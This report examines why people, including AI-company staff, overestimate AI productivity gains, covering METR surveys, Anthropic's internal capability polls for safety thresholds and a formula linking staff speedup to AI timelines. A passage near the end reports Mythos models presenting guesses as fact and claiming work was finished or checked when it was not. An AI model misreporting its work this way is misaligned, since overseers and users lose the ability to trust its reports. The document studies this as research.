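Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers, asking about value and speed separately. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three questions about value, and the median for speed was 3 times. METR had expected speed to be higher, but was surprised that the difference wasn't larger.

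When asked about other years, the median respondent put the value of AI at 1.3 times in March 2025 and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what the programmers in the first trial had believed, since a task that takes 24% less time goes 1.32 times as fast. METR had measured a slowdown in roughly the period the respondents were recalling. Their memories could still be accurate, because they did different work from the trial's programmers and most of them probably weren't veteran maintainers of huge projects.

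METR's own staff reported less added value than any other group in the survey, and METR suggests four possible reasons. The staff know about the gap in the 2025 trial and may have corrected their answers for it, or corrected too much. Their work may also differ from other people's, or give them less freedom to switch to the tasks that AI does best. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Low answers from people who know about a bias are not necessarily accurate, just as the observers' late predictions in the planning fallacy experiments were not.

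The highest answers look exaggerated. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more and lacked the information to judge another two. The seventh did seem to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the quantity of this person's work had increased more than its value.

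Even careful respondents had trouble with the questions. One question asked how long it would have taken them to produce equally valuable work without AI, and another asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. Their answers to the two should have matched but didn't. The sample is also unlikely to be typical, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond.

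Comparing the survey with the follow-up trial suggests that people still overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. The threefold speedup reported in the survey means taking 67% less time, while TFD's figure was only 20%, even with a generous allowance for missing data. But the survey's respondents had newer tools and could choose work that suited AI, so overestimation doesn't explain all of the difference.

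### Other studies of felt and measured help

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI and programming, found stronger positive effects where researchers asked people for their impressions than where they measured performance. Another review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), puts the gap between the highest claims, from users and vendors, and the lowest independent measurements at about 70 percentage points. These comparisons mix different tools, tasks and people. METR also points out that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better AI could account for part of the gap. To avoid these problems, a study has to compare the beliefs and results of similar people on the same tasks.

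*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted and actual time savings from AI on short everyday tasks, such as adding two numbers or summarising a paragraph. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them, with or without a chatbot. The first group expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task. The measured saving was 7.5 seconds, which was small enough to be due to chance. On the easier tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower, mainly because typing a request took longer than doing the task.

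The planning fallacy can't explain this result. It should also make people underestimate how long their unaided work takes, but their predictions for that were about right (99 seconds against an actual 93.7). They misjudged only the time they would take with AI, expecting 43 seconds when it took 86. They expected much smaller savings from another person's help.

Using AI didn't correct the mistake. In a further experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, while those who had worked alone chose it for 27.7%. The first group was also more inclined to think AI was faster. In a companion study of 1,237 people, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that frequent AI users misjudged the time savings as much as other people did. Those who worked with AI also reported less mental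 effort even though they were no faster overall, which fits the idea that people mistake ease for speed. However, tasks that take a minute or two are a poor guide to a week of research, because typing a request takes up a much smaller share of the time on a long task.

Doctors have made a similar misjudgement about software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a study of 252 physicians, 86.5% of whom felt they were spending less time on documentation. Heavier use of the software was associated with modest time savings. But the doctors who felt they had saved time were no more likely to have done so than the others, whereas the programmers in METR's trial at least knew where AI helped them most.

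Lobentanzer also describes an exception from an earlier trial. Freelance programmers who used GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, built a simple web server 56% faster than those without it, but guessed it had made them only about 35% more productive. They may have underestimated the help, although the confidence interval for the measured gain ran from 21% to 89%, so their guess could have been right. The task was small, self-contained and the same for everyone. People may judge AI's help better on such tasks than on a large project where its mistakes surface hours later.

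### People who build AI

Most of the people in these studies used AI and did not build it. For the engineers and researchers who do build it, the available measurements mostly start from their output:

- Epoch AI studied 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days produced changes that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier.
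- Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that AI agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output, if each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him.
- METR (2026) analysed transcripts of seven of its own technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and estimated that they did those tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast.

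These figures are much higher than any in the trials, but they are closer to uplift on new tasks than to uplift in value. Epoch AI treats its estimate as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. METR calls its figure a soft upper bound for a similar reason. Epoch AI also used an AI model to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, so those estimates may contain errors.

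None of these measurements tests whether AI developers overrate the help they get from AI. That would take a trial like METR's inside an AI company, with staff estimating how much AI helps them before and after. It would be even harder to run than METR's follow-up, because people who build AI agents are probably among the least willing to work without them. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the value of their colleagues' work, because they may judge it more objectively.

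### From a wrong level to a wrong date

A person can misjudge how much AI helps today and still forecast AGI accurately. Someone who bases a date on benchmark trends or computing power may not consider how much AI seems to help them. A forecaster who does consider it can still estimate its growth correctly if they exaggerate by the same proportion each time. The survey's median answers imply that AI's value to workers grew by 54% in a year, from 1.3 times to 2 times. If respondents had overstated both figures by 25%, the true figures would be 1.04 and 1.6, and the growth would be the same.

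The forecaster would then have the right growth rate but start from too high a level of uplift. At 54% a year, growth makes up an exaggeration of a quarter in about six months, so AI would reach any given level of uplift about six months later than predicted. At the 25% growth that respondents expected for the following year, the delay would be a year. If the exaggeration had grown between the two dates, perhaps because newer tools feel easier to use, some of the apparent progress would be error and the delay would be longer still.

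## What is known of forecasts inside AI companies

Most public timelines from AI companies come from chief executives or former employees. The little that is known about current employees' views mostly concerns what their company's newest model can already do, rather than when AGI will arrive. These views matter for timelines because a forecaster who misjudges AI's current abilities may also misjudge how much progress is left to make.

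### OpenAI's staff vote

Hao (2020) reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* that OpenAI's employees vote every year on when AGI will arrive. Half thought it likely within 15 years, by about 2035. The published researchers AI Impacts polled in 2016 and 2022 gave dates about 25 years later. The real gap is probably smaller, because those researchers were forecasting high-level machine intelligence, which is a more demanding standard than most definitions of AGI.

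Staff mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond, so some may not have thought hard about it. Their estimates also differed widely, which is evidence against the strict entry rule in the earlier model of recruitment, because that rule would make staff's estimates much more alike.

By the end of 2024, the researchers' date had moved to 2042, seven years later than the 2035 date from OpenAI's vote. Outsiders' forecasts have moved towards what insiders believed in 2020, as they would if insiders had better information. But OpenAI's staff may have changed their forecasts too, and nobody can test either date yet.

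### Sixteen opinions about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Under the company's safety policy at the time, a model that could do this would trigger extra precautions. The usual automated tests no longer helped because the model passed most of them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

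Eleven survey respondents thought the model was unlikely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools and software around it. Three thought this was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Some of those last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, or reporting that it barely raised their own productivity. Anthropic contacted all five and said they had either been judging an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then summarised the result as 0 of 16.

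That summary was slightly wrong. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question.

The first answers could reflect optimism inside the company. Nearly a third of the group credited the model with an ability that almost none of them would defend after more thought. Programmers in METR's trial also overestimated AI. But the follow-up may have influenced the answers, because an unusual view may be harder to defend to a colleague than on a form.

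The follow-up was also one-sided. If two of the eleven people who answered "unlikely" had also misread the question and would have switched to "likely", nobody would have found out. Correcting mistakes in only one direction shifts the total in that direction, even when every correction is right. METR rated this a minor problem and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations.

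### Pressure to give a low answer

METR was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 45% or 1%. These options are good enough for finding out what most staff expect, but not for establishing that a dangerous ability is very unlikely.

The wording may also have lowered the answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the company's name for a stricter level of safeguards, and its first line stated that the answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this framing could lead staff to understate what the model could do.

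This pressure works against optimism. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Someone who wants to release a model without that extra work has a reason to judge it less capable, while a chief executive talking to investors has a reason to judge it more capable. The same company can therefore lean towards early dates in its public forecasts and low estimates of capability in its safety assessments, so readers of an internal judgement need to know its purpose.

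The pressure may not have been strong in this case. Anthropic described its conclusion as more tenuous than for any earlier model, and it published the kind of risk report that crossing the threshold would have required. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the original risk report, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the evidence in the original report alone.

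The survey question was also a forecast for the three months ending in May 2026. In April, Anthropic concluded that even a more capable model didn't amount to an entry-level researcher. On that evidence, the eleven who answered "unlikely" were right and the five others were at first too optimistic. The test is imperfect because once a better model existed, people had little reason to spend months turning the old one into a replacement researcher.

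### The next model and a different threshold

In February, Anthropic forecast "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross a threshold in its policy. By April, it had replaced that threshold with a more demanding one, so later decisions under the policy can't show whether the forecast was right. A model crosses the new threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace.

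When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, it asked staff whether the model could replace entry-level workers. Of 18 respondents, one thought the company already had a drop-in replacement, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one within three months. Anthropic did not follow up with respondents, but suspected that these numbers would have fallen if it had.

If these were five different people, they made up 28% of the group, compared with 31% for the first answers about Opus 4.6. Although Mythos Preview was much more capable, staff were no more likely to think it could replace a junior colleague. A real change could easily go undetected in samples this small. Staff may also expect more of a replacement once they have seen where the previous model failed. They reported that Mythos Preview still struggled to manage ambiguous week-long tasks, check its own work and understand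 the organisation's priorities.

Anthropic based its decision about Mythos Preview mainly on everyday experience of using the model. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, talked to employees, watched how research was going, and concluded that the model wasn't close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this conclusion. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 in June, Claude Opus 5 in July, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

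### Staff reports of rising productivity

Anthropic's staff have reported larger and larger productivity gains from AI. In August 2025, Anthropic asked 132 engineers and researchers to estimate their gains at that time and a year earlier (Anthropic, 2025). Surveys about Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview followed in 2026.

| Period | People surveyed | Productivity compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024, recalled a year later | 132 | 1.2 times |
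| August 2025 | 132 | 1.5 times |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 times |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 130 | About 4 times |

The number of respondents in the last row comes from METR, which describes the survey as a poll on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The poll was separate from the 18-person survey about replacing researchers.

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic had previously surveyed mostly its heaviest users of AI but for Opus 4.6 deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure teams. With 16 respondents, one person can also change the result a lot. Gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. If everyone answered and only one person reported 700%, removing that answer would lower the mean to about 115%.

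The fourfold figure is a geometric mean, found by multiplying all n answers together and taking the nth root. For answers of 2, 4 and 8, the geometric mean is 4 and the ordinary mean is 4.7. A reader of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* divided 4 by the earlier ordinary mean of 2.52 and concluded that Mythos Preview improved productivity 59% more than Opus 4.6 did. Since an ordinary mean is never smaller than a geometric one, comparing the same kind of mean would give an increase of at least 59%. Some of that increase may be due to differences between the two groups surveyed.

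It is also unclear what respondents meant by productivity. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys report their uplift on new tasks, which tends to be higher than their uplift in value. In the 2025 survey, staff used Claude in 59% of their work and estimated that 27% of the work it helped with wouldn't otherwise have been done, which is about 16% of all their work. If those extra tasks were worthless, a 50% gain in output would be a gain in value of roughly 26% (1.5 × 0.84 = 1.26). They were presumably worth something, so the gain in value would be between 26% and 50%, assuming the percentages refer to shares of output and the original 50% was accurate.

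Anthropic pointed out that programmers in METR's trial overestimated AI's help. It thought its own staff might do better because they avoided giving Claude the kinds of tasks that caused trouble in the trial. It also reported that the number of code changes merged per engineer per day rose 67% when its engineering teams adopted Claude Code. This roughly supports the 50% gain that staff reported, but a count of changes doesn't measure their value.

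### What a fourfold gain would mean for timelines

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that the fourfold figure was either misleading or alarming. Interpreted strictly, it would mean that Anthropic would be just as productive without AI if its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as programming. He thought this very unlikely. His own rough guess was 1.55 times for all work and 1.75 times for research engineering.

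Greenblatt then estimated how much faster AI would progress if the claim were true. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as people's time, so making staff four times as fast doesn't make research four times as fast. He used the formula

R = L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where R is the speed of progress in AI research, L is how many times faster staff work, and C is how many times more computing power they have for experiments. If both L and C doubled, R would double too. If staff work four times as fast with the same computing power, R = 4^0.55 ≈ 2.14, which he rounds to 2.15.

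AI also improves because companies train models with more computing power, which faster research doesn't directly affect. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Overall progress would then be

P = (2/3) × 2.14 + 1/3 ≈ 1.76

times as fast as without AI, or about 1.75 in his rounding.

| Staff work faster by | Research progresses faster by | AI progresses faster by |
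|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (his guess) | 1.27 times | 1.18 times |
| 4 times | 2.14 times | 1.76 times |
| 5.3 times | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 40 times | 7.6 times | 5.4 times |

The result depends heavily on the exponents, which are guesses. Greenblatt thinks the exponent for labour could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. With a fourfold gain, AI would progress between 1.34 and 2.09 times as fast. He also trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, so the last row of the table is a rough illustration.

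Anthropic staff reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain, but the company estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take a gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold. Greenblatt's formula requires only a 5.3-fold gain, and he understood that the AI Futures Project's model requires about an eightfold one. For his formula to match Anthropic's estimate, its exponent for labour would have to be about 0.25, slightly below the range he considers plausible. A fourfold gain would then make AI progress only about 1.27 times as fast.

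Anthropic and Greenblatt may be measuring different things. If the survey mostly captured enthusiasm, or the speed of individual tasks, a reported fortyfold gain could be a much smaller one in Greenblatt's sense. He asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it, because a company that needs a fortyfold gain before it expects a doubling will worry later than one that needs a fivefold gain.

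Averages of individual speedups can also overstate the speedup of a whole project. Suppose one person must finish ten weeks of work before a colleague can start another ten. AI makes the first person eight times as fast and the second twice as fast. The geometric mean of their speedups is 4, but the project goes from 20 weeks to 6.25, a speedup of only 3.2.

If Greenblatt came to believe in a true fourfold gain, his median estimate for the arrival of an automated coder (an AI that could take over a company's programming) would fall from four years away to about 1.3. His median for AI that matches people at AI research would fall from five years to 2.5. Almost all of this change would come from concluding that AI is already closer to those milestones, rather than from expecting faster progress.

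For someone who reasons this way, an exaggerated staff survey could produce a large error in a timeline, even if every later step was sound. An employee who believes in a fourfold gain can argue for a very early date just as well as an outsider who assumes a 1.5-fold gain can argue for a later one. Greenblatt thinks better measurement could settle this disagreement. He expects that some people at Anthropic would lengthen their timelines if the gain proved much lower than they think.

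### Checking staff impressions against other measurements

Some of the best evidence about optimism inside Anthropic comes from the first weeks that staff used Mythos Preview. Several people claimed that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, colleagues had credited the model with a discovery when it had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had checked only claims of success. Staff may also have overlooked some of the model's contributions, though it seems unlikely that they missed many major ones.

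People may overestimate how much time a model saves them if they make the estimate before discovering that it misreported its work. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5 and found 41 in which the model presented an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. Anthropic noted in September that Mythos 5.1 also exaggerated how complete its work was.

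Anthropic also tracks progress with an index that combines many benchmark scores. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, the index had recently been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company placed the change in trend. Anthropic didn't think AI had doubled its pace of progress, partly because the researchers behind the improvements said AI hadn't helped them much. They may be good judges of how much AI helped, but they may also give themselves too much of the credit.

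Anthropic also argued that any speedup before Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so it wasn't evidence about what Mythos Preview itself could do. Greenblatt thought this was backwards, because if weaker models had already made research much faster, a stronger one should make it faster still.

By September, Anthropic thought the jump had been a one-off, because later models had improved at roughly the old rate from a higher starting point. It reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI, though its August risk report had noted early signs of possible acceleration. It warned that its measures lagged behind events. Anthropic also tested whether models could find the causes of problems that its engineers had already solved. It thought a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

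In the same card, METR assessed Mythos 5.1 and suspected that staff had overestimated the gain from Mythos Preview, though it didn't calculate its own figure. METR expected Mythos 5.1 to help researchers noticeably, but not to carry out leading research projects of several weeks on its own.

Another of Anthropic's measurements rose much faster. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to classify which work Claude had led. Those models might overstate Claude's role, especially if they relied on its descriptions of what it had done.

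If the 26% figure is accurate, and Claude's share is added to as much human work as before, the total would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times as large, rather than four times. The overall gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, but the gain in value would be smaller if Claude leads less important work. Greenblatt similarly argues that AI could do 90% of the work and still help much less than making every employee ten times as fast.

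The evidence changed again in November, when METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress led the AI Futures Project to calculate that AI would be progressing 1.7 times as fast as it used to. In Greenblatt's formula, that speed corresponds to staff working about 3.7 times as fast. If both the calculation and the formula are right, staff may have been about seven months too early when they reported a fourfold gain in April. They would still have overestimated, but by much less than it seemed when Greenblatt thought the true figure was 1.55. However, METR's estimate has a wide range, and the formula could easily be wrong.

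### Better ways to ask staff

METR recommended that Anthropic make its surveys easier to interpret by letting respondents give any percentage, or at least choose an option such as "less than 1%". It also recommended using a larger sample and neutral wording, and reporting how long each person had used the model and with what access. METR also suggested tracking how efficiently new algorithms use computing power and how much the company spends on different parts of AI research.

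Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. He also wanted precise estimates from senior figures, such as the company's co-founder Jared Kaplan, and surveys by an outside organisation that would ask the same questions at every AI company. He preferred to hear from employees who understood the different meanings of productivity and were interested in forecasting, rather than from a representative sample.

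His approach would probably give a better estimate of how much AI helps, but it is less suitable for finding out whether a company's staff are biased. Employees interested in AI forecasting may also be the ones who joined because they expected fast progress. A company could survey everyone and separately report the answers of those who had studied the question. That would show both what the whole staff believes and whether careful thought leads to different answers.

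METR would also like to survey the same people repeatedly, so that it could compare the gain each person predicted for the next year with the gain they reported a year later. This would show whether people consistently predict larger gains than they later report, but not whether those reports are accurate.

The median respondent in METR's survey of technical workers said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR doesn't put much weight on this, partly because an AI model estimated the salaries and partly because employers receive most of the benefit. In a future survey, METR might also make the question less hypothetical by actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month, and ask employers what payment they would accept for the loss.

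None of these proposals would measure bias in AGI timelines directly. Uplift surveys cover current work, and the replacement question covered only the next three months. To do so, a company would have to ask staff for the probability of AGI by given dates, record their answers before anyone discussed them, and include nearer milestones for which it could score the forecasts.

Outsiders would still depend on companies for much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted many of its leading measures of acceleration from the public version of its August risk report. METR saw some private material when it reviewed the Opus 4.6 survey, but Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to let the company redact material but not block publication. The problem was greatest with Mythos Preview. Anthropic hadn't released the model to the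 public, so outsiders couldn't try it, and the fourfold figure was almost the only direct public evidence of how much it was speeding up the company's work.
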